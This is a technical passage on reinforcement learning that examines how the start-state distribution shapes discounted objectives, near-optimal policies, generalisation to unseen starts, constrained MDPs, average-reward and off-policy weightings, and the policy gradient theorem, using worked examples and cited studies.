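J(π\*) − J(π) = Σₛ ρ(s) [V\*(s) − V(s)]

The bracketed term is the policy's shortfall in s. It is never negative, so a gain in one state cannot make up for a loss in another. The sum is therefore zero only if the shortfall is zero in every state with ρ(s) > 0. If ρ covers all states, a policy that maximises J is uniformly optimal, whatever the exact weights. For instance, if 99.9% of episodes begin in Y instead of half, the highest J rises from 1.9 to 1.9998, but (go, stop) is still the only policy that attains it.

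### States that the agent never visits

If every episode begins in Y, J equals V(Y), which is 2 for any policy that stops in Y, whatever it does in X. The policy (stop, stop) maximises J even though its value in X is 1 instead of 1.8, because X has zero weight in the average.

A policy that maximises J still acts optimally in a state with a start probability of zero if the agent reaches that state. For example, if every episode begins in X, only (go, stop) maximises J, because the agent passes through Y and a bad action there would lower V(X).

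Grand-Clément compares a policy that maximises J to a Nash equilibrium in game theory, and a stationary uniformly optimal policy to a subgame perfect equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but players may plan bad moves for positions that never arise. A subgame perfect equilibrium requires good play from every position, including those the game never reaches.

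The analogy is limited because a foolish plan can be useful in a game. A shop may deter a rival by threatening a ruinous price war that it never has to fight. The environment in an MDP does not react to the agent's plans, so (stop, stop) gains nothing from its bad action in X, and that action lowers its return only when the agent starts there.

Dewanto and Gallagher count this dependence on ρ as a drawback of discounting. In a unichain problem, by contrast, a policy with the highest average reward achieves it from every start state. But the average reward is unaffected by any loss that happens only once, so in the two-state example even (go, go) is uniformly optimal by this standard. The advantage of average reward is more convincing in the recurrent problems for which Dewanto and Gallagher recommend it, because there the agent keeps returning to every state under every policy.

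### How much can a nearly optimal policy lose in one state?

Suppose that J(π) is within ε of the maximum. The weighted shortfalls ρ(s)[V\*(s) − V(s)] then add up to at most ε. None of them is negative, so none can exceed ε on its own:

V\*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε/ρ(s)

With ε = 0.01 and ρ(s) = 0.001, the shortfall can reach 10. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, the value of a state can't exceed 10. The policy could collect nothing from a state where the best policy collects the maximum, and J would fall by only 0.01.

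The shortfall in a state equals this bound when the whole loss comes from that state. If one in 1,000 episodes of the two-state example begins in X, the policy (stop, stop) has a J of 1.999, which is 0.0008 below the maximum. Dividing 0.0008 by 0.001, the probability of starting in X, gives the policy's shortfall there, 0.8. Testing may not reveal this shortfall, because there is a 37% chance that none of 1,000 test episodes begins in X.

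The bound can be much too pessimistic for a state that the agent often reaches later in an episode. Let π be a stationary policy and let T be the step at which the agent first visits s, with γᵀ counted as 0 if it never does. Then

V\*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε / E[γᵀ]

To prove this, construct a policy that follows π until the agent first reaches s and follows π\* from then on. The rewards before step T are the same as under π. From step T onwards, the expected return is V\*(s) instead of V(s), and this improvement is discounted by γᵀ. Hence

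J(switching policy) − J(π) = E[γᵀ] × [V\*(s) − V(s)]

The switching policy has to remember whether it has already visited s. No policy with memory has a higher J than π\*, so the left-hand side is at most ε. Dividing by E[γᵀ] gives the bound.

T is 0 with probability ρ(s), so E[γᵀ] is at least ρ(s) and the new bound is never worse than the old one. Setting ε to zero shows that a stationary policy that maximises J has no shortfall in any state it visits with positive probability.

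If every episode of the two-state example begins in X and the policy always goes, the old bound does not limit the shortfall in Y because ρ(Y) = 0. The new bound limits it to ε/0.9.

The bound is weaker when the first visit to s happens later. The table shows it for ε = 0.01 and a first visit at step 100.

| Share of episodes that reach s | γ | E[γᵀ] | Largest possible shortfall by this bound |
|---|---|---|---|
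| All | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.027 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.00037 | 27 |
| All | 0.9 | 0.000027 | 376 |

In the last row, every episode passes through s, but if rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 10, so the bound rules out nothing. A low discount factor can therefore hide poor behaviour late in an episode, just as a low start probability hides it at the beginning.

### Tracing a loss to particular actions

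The performance difference lemma expresses the gap between two policies in terms of single actions. If we call the policies "old" and "new", the lemma says that

J(new) − J(old) = Σₛ,ₐ μ_new(s,a) A_old(s,a)

The performance difference lemma takes the advantages of the new policy's actions, measured under the old policy, and weights them by the new policy's occupancy measure. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) lists a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford among the first to state the lemma.

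For the proof, recall that A_old(s,a) is the expected value of r + γV_old(s′) − V_old(s). Add up the discounted terms along a trajectory of the new policy:

Σₜ γᵗ [rₜ + γV_old(sₜ₊₁) − V_old(sₜ)] = Σₜ γᵗ rₜ − V_old(s₀)

Each V_old term after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so −V_old(s₀) is the only one left. Taking expectations turns the left-hand side into the sum in the lemma. On the right, the expected return is J(new), and the expected value of V_old(s₀) is J(old), because both policies start from the same ρ. *A Reduction from Reinforcement Learning to No-Regret Online Learning* (2019) derives the lemma from the flow constraints instead, and shows that V_old can be replaced by any function of the state.

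As a numerical check, let the old policy be (stop, go) and the new one (go, stop), with equal start probabilities. Under the old policy, going in X has an advantage of −1 and stopping in Y has an advantage of 2. The new policy's discounted visits are 0.5 to X and 0.95 to Y, so the difference in average return is −0.5 + 1.9 = 1.4. This matches the result of subtracting the old policy's average return, 0.5, from the new policy's, 1.9. With the old policy's visits of 0.5 and 0.5, the sum would be 0.5, because those visits don't include the new policy's additional visits to Y.

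The loss from taking action a in state s is V\*(s) − Q\*(s,a), where Q\* is the action value under π\*. With π\* as the old policy, the lemma gives a policy's shortfall in a state as the expected sum of these losses along the policy's own path from that state, with the loss at step t multiplied by γᵗ. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) gives a version without discounting for problems of fixed length. If the policy (stop, go) starts in X, it loses 0.8 by stopping there. Its mistake in Y adds nothing to this shortfall because it never reaches Y.

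Averaging over ρ gives

J(π\*) − J(π) = Σₛ,ₐ μ(s,a) [V\*(s) − Q\*(s,a)]

If this total is at most ε, the average loss from a single decision in s is at most ε/μ(s), where μ(s) is the discounted number of visits to s. The bound on the full shortfall includes only the first visit. A state that the agent keeps revisiting can therefore have a tiny loss per decision but a considerable shortfall, because the losses accumulate.

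We can also follow the optimal policy's path and measure advantages under π. Starting in X with π equal to (stop, go), the discounted advantages sum to −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8, the same shortfall as before. *Beyond No Regret* (2021) uses this form to analyse a learning algorithm. An error in a state then counts in proportion to how often the optimal policy visits that state, so the algorithm needs less accuracy in states that are hard to reach.

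### Bad luck and bad starting points

J is the mean of the return, so it does not show how widely returns vary or why. The variance of the return has two parts:

Var(G) = Σₛ ρ(s) Var(G | s₀ = s) + Σₛ ρ(s) [V(s) − J]²

The first part of the variance is how much returns vary by chance among trajectories that begin in the same state, and the second is how much values vary across start states. The split comes from writing G − J as [G − V(s₀)] + [V(s₀) − J], squaring it, and averaging. For any given start state, the first bracket averages to zero and the second is constant, so their product averages to zero and only the averages of the two squares remain.

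The policy with memory described earlier stops in Y only if the episode began in X. The stationary policy with the same occupancy measure has the same J but very different values for the individual start states.

| Policy | V(X) | V(Y) | J | Luck within trajectories | Spread across starts | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With memory | 1.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Stationary | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.002 | 0.90 |

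The policy with memory fails every time it starts in Y, while the stationary one has a reasonable chance from either start. This difference does not show in the total variance, which is lower for the policy with memory. A tester needs several episodes from each start state to separate the two parts of the variance.

A good policy can still have a large spread in value across start states. Even the optimal policy (go, stop) has a spread of 0.01, because X is a worse place to start. The shortfall V\*(s) − V(s) would distinguish a bad policy from a hard start state, but V\* is usually unknown outside small problems.

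Training can raise J while widening the spread of values across start states. In *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025) started with a policy that imitated expert demonstrations in two sets of small grid worlds, BabyAI and Minigrid. They trained it further on 50 fixed combinations of a layout and a mission, such as "go to the red ball". On the simplest BabyAI task, the policy gradient method REINFORCE raised the average success rate from 34.2% to 73.0%. But given enough attempts at each combination, the original policy solved more of the combinations at least once than the REINFORCE policy did.

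A high average over start states does not mean a high value in every state, because moderate success everywhere and perfect success in only some states can produce similar averages. A policy that succeeds 30% of the time from every start state will solve almost all of them within 20 attempts. A policy that always succeeds from 70% of start states and never from the rest has a much higher average, but extra attempts do not help it solve more of them.

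### Agents tested from other starting points

A trained neural network still produces an output for states it has never visited, and what it learned elsewhere may carry over to them. How well it carries over has to be tested, because J on the training start states doesn't determine it.

Hamid and colleagues tested this by keeping the layouts and missions the same and moving the agent's start, often to a different room, but only to positions from which the task was still solvable. Besides REINFORCE and PPO, they tested their own method, Poly-PPO, which rewards groups of trajectories for being both successful and varied. The table gives success rates in per cent from the training starts and from the new ones.

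| Task | Before further training | REINFORCE | PPO | Poly-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goto | 34.2 → 30.2 | 73.0 → 41.3 | 46.2 → 21.1 | 80.2 → 60.6 |
| Pickup | 21.4 → 15.2 | 39.8 → 22.0 | 33.4 → 12.5 | 63.2 → 33.4 |
| Synthseq | 20.2 → 20.0 | 45.4 → 19.3 | 32.2 → 16.6 | 47.0 → 30.6 |
| Bosslevel | 20.6 → 23.8 | 33.4 → 22.5 | 38.8 → 26.6 | 45.2 → 34.3 |
| Four Rooms | 70.4 → 65.0 | 89.6 → 82.7 | 89.2 → 15.3 | 92.4 → 88.7 |

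In Four Rooms, REINFORCE and PPO were nearly tied on the training starts, but from the new starts REINFORCE succeeded 82.7% of the time and PPO only 15.3%. The new starts were not much harder in themselves, since the policy from before further training did only about 5 points worse on them. In four of the five tasks, PPO did worse from the new starts than the policy it had begun with, so training improved the average over ρ but damaged behaviour elsewhere. Poly-PPO held up best, although its objective may not be the only reason, because during training it also starts extra trajectories from states partway through earlier ones, which gives it a wider range of starting points.

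Further training from the new start states does not always fix the problem quickly. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) trained agents to reach a target on a 30 × 30 grid, always starting from the bottom side. After 250 episodes, they moved the starts to the right side, changed nothing else, and trained the agents for another 150 episodes. They compared PPO with a deep Q-network (DQN) and advantage actor-critic (A2C), which learns a policy and a value function together.

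| Method | Success before the change | Average success after it | Success at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.958 | 0.553 | 0.484 |
| A2C | 0.813 | 0.724 | 0.808 |
| PPO | 0.733 | 0.593 | 0.624 |

DQN had the highest success rate before the change and the lowest after it. A2C almost regained its earlier level. These are averages over only five runs, which often varied widely, so the ranking is less certain than the general decline.

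A new maze can also count as a new start state. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) point out that if the agent's observations are Markov, the first one must already contain everything about the maze that affects rewards and transitions. Drawing a random maze is then the same as drawing s₀ from ρ, and many tests of generalisation are therefore tests on start states that had zero weight in training. Wibowo and colleagues classify road layouts this way in their reanalysis of a simulated driving benchmark. Agents trained on highways had to drive on roads with roundabouts, narrow sections and tunnels. Six of the seven methods lost more than 80% of their approximate training score, and the seventh lost 58%.

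Weltevrede and colleagues use a small example to show how an agent can maximise J in training and still learn the wrong rule. The agent has to reach the centre of a cross from one of four arms, and each starting arm has its own background colour. Along the best paths, the colour alone predicts the right action, so an agent can succeed from every training start by looking only at the colour. Such an agent has no basis for choosing an action when the background is white. If the agent trains on all the states it can reach, including those off the best paths, colour alone no longer predicts the right action.

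They also added some random transitions to the data of a DQN agent in Four Rooms. This hardly changed its training performance but slightly improved its performance in unseen layouts. Starting each training episode with a period of pure exploration, which in effect widens the start distribution, helped more.

Mathematical work on a simpler kind of problem helps explain when learning carries over to new starts. *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that has to bring a vector x to zero. At each step x changes to Ax + Bu, where A and B are fixed matrices. The action is u = Kx, and the agent learns the matrix K. If the training starts do not span the whole space, infinitely many matrices K have the lowest possible training cost, but their costs from other starts can differ arbitrarily. One of these matrices is optimal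 from every start, but the training cost does not distinguish it from the others.

Whether the agent learns anything about unseen starts depends on which states the system visits during training. Suppose that there are two dimensions and every episode starts along the first. If A moves x partly into the second dimension, the agent also gets practice there and can learn something useful about unseen starts. If x always stays in the first dimension, training never changes what K does in the second. Razin and colleagues prove that learning does not carry over to unseen starts without enough of this exploration, and that it can carry over perfectly in a system designed to provide it. They also prove that, on average, some learning carries over in randomly generated systems.

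Designers can also change ρ to make training easier, and J on the new starts is then a poor guide to performance on the real task. In *Where It Breaks*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to play Pac-Man on mazes described in text. In the last stage of training, many episodes resumed from states saved shortly before the agent had died in an earlier game. In one batch the agent succeeded in all 192 attempts. But 132 of those resumed from just eleven saved states in two mazes, and 96 of the 132 began with at most 15 of the original 118 pellets left, including 48 with only one. On unfamiliar mazes of the same difficulty, played from the beginning, the best result was 78 clears in 96 attempts. The two results come from separate training runs and different mazes, so the change in starting point does not explain the whole gap.

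## Which states should count when no available policy is best in all of them?

A policy that is best in every state exists because the agent can choose its action in each state separately. A robot whose camera shows the same picture in two places cannot choose separately for each, and neither can a neural network that is too small to distinguish them. Improving the action in one state may then lower the return from another, so the best available policy can depend on the weights in ρ.

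### One action probability for two states

Suppose the agent in the two-state example cannot tell X from Y, so it must stop with the same probability p in both. If it starts in Y, it collects 2 with probability p. If it starts in X, it either stops immediately for a reward of 1 or goes to Y, where it has a second chance to stop. The values are

V(Y) = 2p

V(X) = p + (1 − p) × 0.9 × 2p = 2.8p − 1.8p²

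| p | V(X) | V(Y) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 7/9 | 1.09 | 1.56 |
| 0.9 | 1.06 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |

Raising p from 1/2 to 7/9 improves both values. Beyond 7/9, every further increase raises V(Y) and lowers V(X), so comparing the values state by state cannot rank these policies. J can, once we know the probability w of starting in X:

J = w(2.8p − 1.8p²) + (1 − w)2p

The derivative with respect to p is zero at p = (2 + 0.8w)/(3.6w). For w up to 5/7 this is at least 1, so the agent should always stop. For higher w it should sometimes go, and the best p falls to 0.84 at w = 0.9 and to 7/9 at w = 1. When the agent could see the state, (go, stop) was best for every w.

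For w above 5/7, the best policy without memory is now random, whereas an agent that sees the state always has a deterministic policy that maximises J. If the episode is still running after the first step, the agent must be in Y, so an agent that counts its steps can always stop there. Its best first action still depends on ρ, because stopping gives J = 2 − w and going gives 1.8w, so it should go if w is above 5/7. At w = 0.9 it gets J = 1.62, compared with 1.14 for the best policy without memory.

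### Grouping states together

Designers often use state aggregation, which makes an agent treat a group of states alike, either to save computation or because its sensors can't tell them apart. In *Strategic Concealment of Environment Representations in Competitive Games*, Guan, Maity and Tsiotras (2025) study an attacker that crosses a grid using a map that is detailed in some regions and coarse in others. The attacker must use the same action probabilities in every cell of a given region of its map. Guan and colleagues point out that the best policy then depends on the start distribution, even if episodes can begin in every state.

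The agent has to choose a compromise for each group, and each state counts in proportion to its discounted visits μ(s). In the two-state example, a small increase in p changes J at the rate

Σₛ μ(s) [Q(s,stop) − Q(s,go)]

Suppose every episode begins in X and p is 7/9. The agent visits X once, and stopping there is worth 0.4 less than going. It makes 0.2 discounted visits to Y, where stopping is worth 2 more than going. Weighted by visits, these differences are −0.4 and +0.4, which cancel, so raising or lowering p would not help.

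Aggregation also makes the best policy harder to compute. In terms of the occupancy measure, the agent must satisfy

μ(X,stop) μ(Y,go) = μ(X,go) μ(Y,stop)

This condition multiplies unknowns together, so the occupancy program is no longer linear. Guan and colleagues instead solve a bilinear program once for each cell from which the attacker might have to continue. In their game, a defender who knows the attacker's map can exploit it. If the map is coarse near the goal, the defender can place a barrier there that forces the attacker to move partly at random to get around it.

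Even when one policy in a restricted class is best from every start, an algorithm that makes small improvements may not find it. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (DeWeese and Qu, 2026) gives an example with two places, left and right. Moving between them carries a penalty of 2, staying on the left carries a penalty of 1 per step, and staying on the right carries none. The agent must choose "right" with the same probability θ in both places, and γ is 0.8. Always choosing "right" gives a total discounted penalty of 2 from the left and 0 from the right, the lowest possible totals. Always choosing "left" gives 5 from the left and 6 from the right.

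If the agent always chooses "left", however, a slight increase in θ raises its average cost. A single step to the right has a cost of 2, and so does the step back, which together raise the total discounted cost from 5 to 6.8. DeWeese and Qu start 40% of episodes on the right, but no other start distribution would help. If m is the share of episodes that start on the right, the slope of the average cost at θ = 0 is 9 − 3m, which is positive for every m from 0 to 1.

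To fix this, DeWeese and Qu test what happens when the agent holds its choice for k steps. Choosing "right" four times in a row before returning to the old policy costs 2 + 0.8⁴ × 6 = 4.46 from the left, which is less than 5. They prove that a search based on such trials comes close to the best deterministic policy in the class, with a gap that shrinks exponentially as k grows. The guarantee covers any class of deterministic policies, including those of several cooperating agents that each see only part of the state. However, the best deterministic policy can be a weak standard under aggregation. In the X and Y problem, if every episode begins in X, the best deterministic policy earns 1, while the best random policy earns 1.09.

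### Limits on expected cost

A limit on average wear can make the best policy depend on the start distribution, even if the agent observes the state perfectly. Suppose that going in X causes 1 unit of wear to a part, and the designer allows an average of at most 0.3 units per episode. The agent always stops in Y and goes in X with probability q. The expected wear is wq, so the best choice is q = 0.3/w, or q = 1 if w is below 0.3.

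| Chance w of starting in X | Best q | Average cost | Cost from X | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.74 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.24 |

At w = 0.5, the policy satisfies the limit on average, but its expected cost from X is twice the limit. The average stays within the limit only because episodes that begin in Y have zero cost. If the start distribution later shifts towards X, the same policy breaks the limit.

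*Finding* such a policy therefore requires a start distribution from the outset. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) works through another two-state problem, where the best policy is unique and is random for all but two start distributions. *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011) gives an example in which an agent that starts in the first state does best with a truck and a forklift. The agent has no useful action planned for a third state because it never gets there. A different start requires a different policy in both this example and the wear example because the state does not record how much of the budget other states have used, so the agent cannot choose the best action in each state independently.

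Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, measured the effect on a simulated pendulum whose pivot lies at the surface of a body of water. The agent should balance the pendulum upright, with limits on expected time under water and expected energy use. They computed the best policy for each of three start distributions and tested each policy on 100 random start distributions. A policy passed if it met both limits and its return was within 0.01 of the best possible.

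| Start distribution used to compute the policy | Share of random start distributions passed |
|---|---|
| Mostly upright | 33% |
| Mostly hanging down | 1% |
| Uniform | 51% |

The policy for upright starts broke the energy limit under most other start distributions. A pendulum that starts upright needs little force, so this policy could assign large forces to positions it rarely reached. The other two policies met the limits more often but were sometimes too cautious, which lowered their return.

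Tercan and Ozay also show how to estimate the loss without solving the problem again. Adding a price λ for each unit of cost to the value program still leaves the start distribution out of its constraints. A solution for one start distribution therefore gives an upper bound on the best J for every other. In the example with wear, an extra unit of budget would raise J by 0.8 at w = 0.5, so λ = 0.8. The bound is

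J ≤ w × 1 + (1 − w) × 2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 2.24 − w

The bound is exact when w is at least 0.3. At w = 0.1 it gives 2.14, while the true maximum is 1.98. On 100 randomly generated problems, the median gap was below 0.3% of the true value even for the most distant start distributions. Checking the pendulum policies with the bound took 0.03 seconds, while solving every case again took about 16 minutes.

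A designer can require the policy to meet the limit from every start state, so that good results from some starts cannot offset violations from others. *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality* (2023) studies this stricter condition. In the example with wear, q could then never exceed 0.3. This would protect the episodes that begin in X but lower J at w = 0.5 by 0.12, from 1.74 to 1.62.

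### Do start states deserve special weight?

When a task restarts, ρ gives the frequency of each start state, which is a reason to weight states by it. But a continuing task may leave its start state and never return. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) argues that discounting does not usefully define a best policy for continuing tasks.

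Their argument begins with the definition of an optimal policy as one with the highest value in every state, which leaves some pairs of policies unranked. This is harmless when each state has its own table entry, because some policy is then best in every state. In the lecture *Demystifying Discounting*, Naik (2024) adds that an algorithm can find this policy without ranking two incomparable ones. By the policy improvement theorem, switching to a better action in one state never lowers the value of any other state, so the algorithm can improve one state at a time until no improvement remains.

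Large problems require function approximation, in which a formula such as a neural network computes the policy from far fewer adjustable numbers than there are states. The formula usually cannot represent the policy that is best in every state, and the policy improvement theorem no longer holds. In the X and Y problem with p = 1, going in X would be worth 1.8 instead of 1, but the agent cannot go more often in X without also going more often in Y.

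Someone therefore has to choose weights for the states, and Naik and colleagues object to using ρ as the weights in a continuing task. Suppose a controller starts cooling a data centre on a cold January morning and then runs for years. With one step per minute and γ = 0.99, 99% of the weight in J falls on the first 7.7 hours. If no policy available to the controller is best in both winter and summer, J will give winter more weight only because the controller started then.

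Any other fixed weighting has a similar problem. Maximising Σ μ₀(s)V(s) for some chosen weights μ₀ is the same as pretending the agent starts from μ₀. The designer also has to give the agent these weights, because it can't observe them as it observes rewards. Naik and colleagues accept that specifying weights may be useful in some applications, but consider it an extension of the usual problem.

### Weighting states by the time spent in them

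A more natural choice for a continuing task is to weight each state by how much time the agent spends there. The stationary distribution ν gives these long-run fractions. It has the property that if the current state is distributed according to ν, so is the next one:

ν(s′) = Σₛ ν(s) P_π(s′|s)

Here P_π(s′|s) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under the policy π. Let r_π(s) be the expected reward in s, so that the average reward is g = Σₛ ν(s)r_π(s). To find the weighted average of the discounted values, multiply the Bellman equation by ν(s) and add over all states:

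Σₛ ν(s)V(s) = Σₛ ν(s)r_π(s) + γ Σₛ′ V(s′) Σₛ ν(s)P_π(s′|s)

By the property of ν, the last inner sum is ν(s′). The right-hand side is therefore g plus γ times the left-hand side, which gives

Σₛ ν(s)V(s) = g/(1−γ)

The discount factor changes the scale of the average value but not the ranking of policies. Even γ = 0, which makes each value equal to the next reward, gives the same ranking as γ = 0.99. In the earlier loop through A, B and C, the average reward was 1 and the values at γ = 0.8 were 6.15, 3.93 and 4.92. Their average is 5, or 1/(1−0.8).

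Sutton and Barto explain the result by adding up the weight that a single reward gets across all the returns that include it. The return that starts at the same step counts the reward in full, the return that starts one step earlier multiplies it by γ, the one before that by γ², and so on. Every reward in an endless sequence therefore has the same total weight, 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). Naik and colleagues conclude that the average reward is the right objective for continuing tasks with function approximation, and that γ is at most a setting of the algorithm.

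It would be easy to infer that ordinary discounted algorithms maximise the average reward whatever γ is. Naik and colleagues show that they do not, with a problem in which the agent has a choice in only one state, state 0. Going left gives a reward of 1 immediately, and going right gives a reward of 2 on the fifth step. Suppose that both routes return to state 0 after five steps. The average reward is then 0.2 on the left and 0.4 on the right, while the values in state 0 are

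V_left(0) = 1/(1−γ⁵) and V_right(0) = 2γ⁴/(1−γ⁵)

An algorithm such as Q-learning, which picks the action with the highest discounted value, moves right only if 2γ⁴ > 1, which requires γ above about 0.84. At γ = 0.8 it moves left and earns half the highest possible average reward.

| Policy | V(0) at γ = 0.8 | Average of V over the states it visits | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1.49 | 1 | 0.2 |
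| Right | 1.22 | 2 | 0.4 |

At γ = 0.8, the left policy has a higher value than the right policy in all nine states. Both policies collect the same rewards until the agent returns to state 0, and from then on left has the higher discounted return. Yet the right policy's weighted average is twice as high, because each policy's average weights the states by how often that policy visits them. An agent that always goes right spends its time in states where a reward of 2 is coming up, and the values of those states rise from 1.52 to 2.97 as the reward gets closer.

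Stationary weighting can therefore rank one policy above another that has a higher discounted value in every state. No fixed set of weights can do this. Such a ranking is reasonable if the designer cares about the long run and uses γ only for convenience. But if γ represents a real preference for early rewards, stationary weighting removes that preference from the objective.

### What the average reward leaves out

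The title of Naik and colleagues' paper is stronger than the argument supports. J with a fixed ρ assigns a number to every policy, so it can rank the policies in any class, including those a neural network can represent. Naik and colleagues consider this objective and reject it because of how it weights states, not because it fails to rank policies. They also don't object to maximising the sum of rewards in an episodic task. An agent that plays thousands of separate games returns to the start states, and a designer who wants the highest average score per game has good reason to weight those states by ρ.

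Switching to the average reward does not remove ρ from such a task. With the one-step reset of Dewanto and Gallagher, ρ becomes part of the transition probabilities. If the agent cannot tell X from Y, its average reward per step is

[w(3p − 2p²) + (1 − w)2p] / [2 + w(1 − p)]

The best p is 1 if at most about 83% of episodes begin in X, and about 0.88 if they all do. The first episode's start state no longer matters, but the distribution of later starts still determines the best p.

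In a task that does not restart, the average reward has the opposite fault to J, since it gives no weight to the early phase. A controller could ruin a machine worth a million euros on its first day and still rank above a careful one if it earned one cent more every day afterwards. In an example from Dewanto and Gallagher, two policies each collect a total reward of 2 before entering a state where every reward is zero, but one collects it sooner. Their undiscounted totals are equal and their average rewards are both zero, and only discounting favours the faster policy.

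The average reward is most convincing when the goal, by definition, does not depend on how a run begins. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, study goals for which adding any finite sequence of events at the start does not change whether the goal is met. "Keep visiting the charging station forever" is such a goal, while "never crash" is not, because a single early crash violates it. For goals of the first kind, they consider it a defect that discounted solutions are sensitive to the start distribution. Their method learns from one uninterrupted run and converges if the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. In their continuing test problems, it outperformed the discounted methods they compared it with.

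### Weights from logged data

In off-policy learning, an agent tries to improve one policy, the target policy, using data collected by another, the behaviour policy b. Each state appears in the data about as often as b visits it, so a common objective weights the target policy's value in each state by ν_b, the stationary distribution of b.

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Emphatic Weightings* (2021) calls this the excursions objective, because it measures how well the target policy would do if the agent switched to it temporarily while following b. This objective suits a designer who plans to depart briefly from current behaviour. A designer who will run the target policy from the start of each episode should weight the states by ρ, even if the data come from b.

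*An Off-policy Policy Gradient Theorem Using Emphatic Weightings* (2018) covers both cases by adding an interest function i(s), which is zero or positive and expresses how much the designer cares about each state:

J_b(π) = Σₛ ν_b(s) i(s) V(s)

If i(s) is 1 in every state, this is the excursions objective. If i(s) is zero outside the start states, only the values of the start states count. The designer can reproduce ρ exactly by setting i(s) = ρ(s)/ν_b(s), if b visits every start state.

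| Weights on V(s) | What determines them | Where they fit |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | How episodes begin | Tasks that restart |
| ν | The policy under evaluation | Continuing tasks judged by long-run reward |
| ν_b | The behaviour policy | Temporary departures from current behaviour |
| ν_b × i | The behaviour policy and the designer | Tasks in which some states matter more than their share of the data |

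In the X and Y problem, the behaviour policy b can change which target policy looks best. Assume every episode starts in X, each new episode begins as soon as the last one ends, and the target policy must again stop with the same probability p in both states. If b always chooses to go in X, half of the logged states are Y. The excursions objective then has w = 1/2 and is highest at p = 1, which earns 1 per episode. If b chooses to go in X 10% of the time, 10/11 of the logged states are X, and the objective is highest at p = 5/6. Setting the interest in Y to zero gives p = 7/9 and a return of 1.09, whichever behaviour policy collected the data.

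If the agent could choose its action in each state separately, (go, stop) would be the best policy under all these objectives with fixed positive weights. The objectives have different best policies here because the states share the parameter p. The same kind of conflict can arise on a much larger scale when one language model uses the same parameters for many prompts.

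## Do policy gradient methods climb this objective?

A policy gradient method repeatedly adjusts the parameters of a policy, such as the weights of a neural network, in the direction that raises an objective fastest. REINFORCE, A2C and PPO are examples. An agent can use a simple formula to estimate the gradient of J from its own trajectories. But most implementations leave a factor of γᵗ out of that formula, and the direction they follow is in general not the gradient of J or of any other function.

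### The policy gradient theorem

Let θ stand for the parameters and ∇ for the list of derivatives with respect to them. Computing ∇J looks difficult because a change in the policy also changes which states the agent visits. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (1999), Sutton, McAllester and colleagues proved a formula for ∇J that contains no derivatives of the visit frequencies. The formula follows in three steps.

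1. The value of a state is the average of its action values, V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a). By the product rule, ∇V(s) = Σₐ Q(s,a) ∇π(a|s) + Σₐ π(a|s) ∇Q(s,a).
2. The reward for the first step and the transition probabilities do not depend on θ, so ∇Q(s,a) = γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) ∇V(s′).
3. Call the first sum in step 1 g(s). Then ∇V(s) = g(s) + γ Σₛ′ P_π(s′|s) ∇V(s′).

The last line is a Bellman equation with g(s) in place of the reward. Averaging the solution of a Bellman equation over ρ gives the same result as adding up the rewards weighted by discounted visits, so

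∇J = Σₛ μ(s) Σₐ Q(s,a) ∇π(a|s)

where μ(s) is the discounted number of visits to s.

In the two-state example, suppose the agent is equally likely to start in X or Y, goes in X with probability p, and stops in Y with probability q. The agent makes 0.5 expected discounted visits to X, where going is worth 1.8q and stopping is worth 1, so the slope of J with respect to p is 0.5(1.8q − 1). It makes 0.5 + 0.45p expected discounted visits to Y, where stopping is worth 2 more than going, so the slope with respect to q is 1 + 0.9p. Differentiating J = ½(1 − p + 1.8pq + 2q) directly gives the same slopes. Going more often in X also increases visits to Y, but the action value of going already includes their value.

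To estimate the gradient from experience, replace ∇π with π∇log π. The formula then becomes an average over trajectories:

∇J = E[Σₜ γᵗ Q(sₜ,aₜ) ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

REINFORCE uses the observed return from step t onwards to estimate Q(sₜ,aₜ). Actor-critic methods learn a value function (the critic) alongside the policy (the actor). They usually replace Q with the advantage, which makes the gradient estimate less noisy. This does not change the gradient itself, because the action probabilities in a state always add up to 1, so their derivatives add up to zero.

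### Learning in states the agent rarely visits

Suppose the policy is a table with one parameter θ(s,a) for each state and action, and the probability of an action is proportional to exp θ(s,a). This is called a tabular softmax policy. The slope of J with respect to θ(s,a) is then

μ(s) π(a|s) A(s,a)

An agent learns slowly in a state it rarely reaches, even when one action there is much better than the others. If one in 1,000 episodes of the two-state example begins in X and the agent already stops in Y, the slope with respect to p is 0.0008 instead of 0.4. The policy (go, stop) is best either way, but the agent needs about 500 times as many gradient steps to learn to go in X at the same step size.

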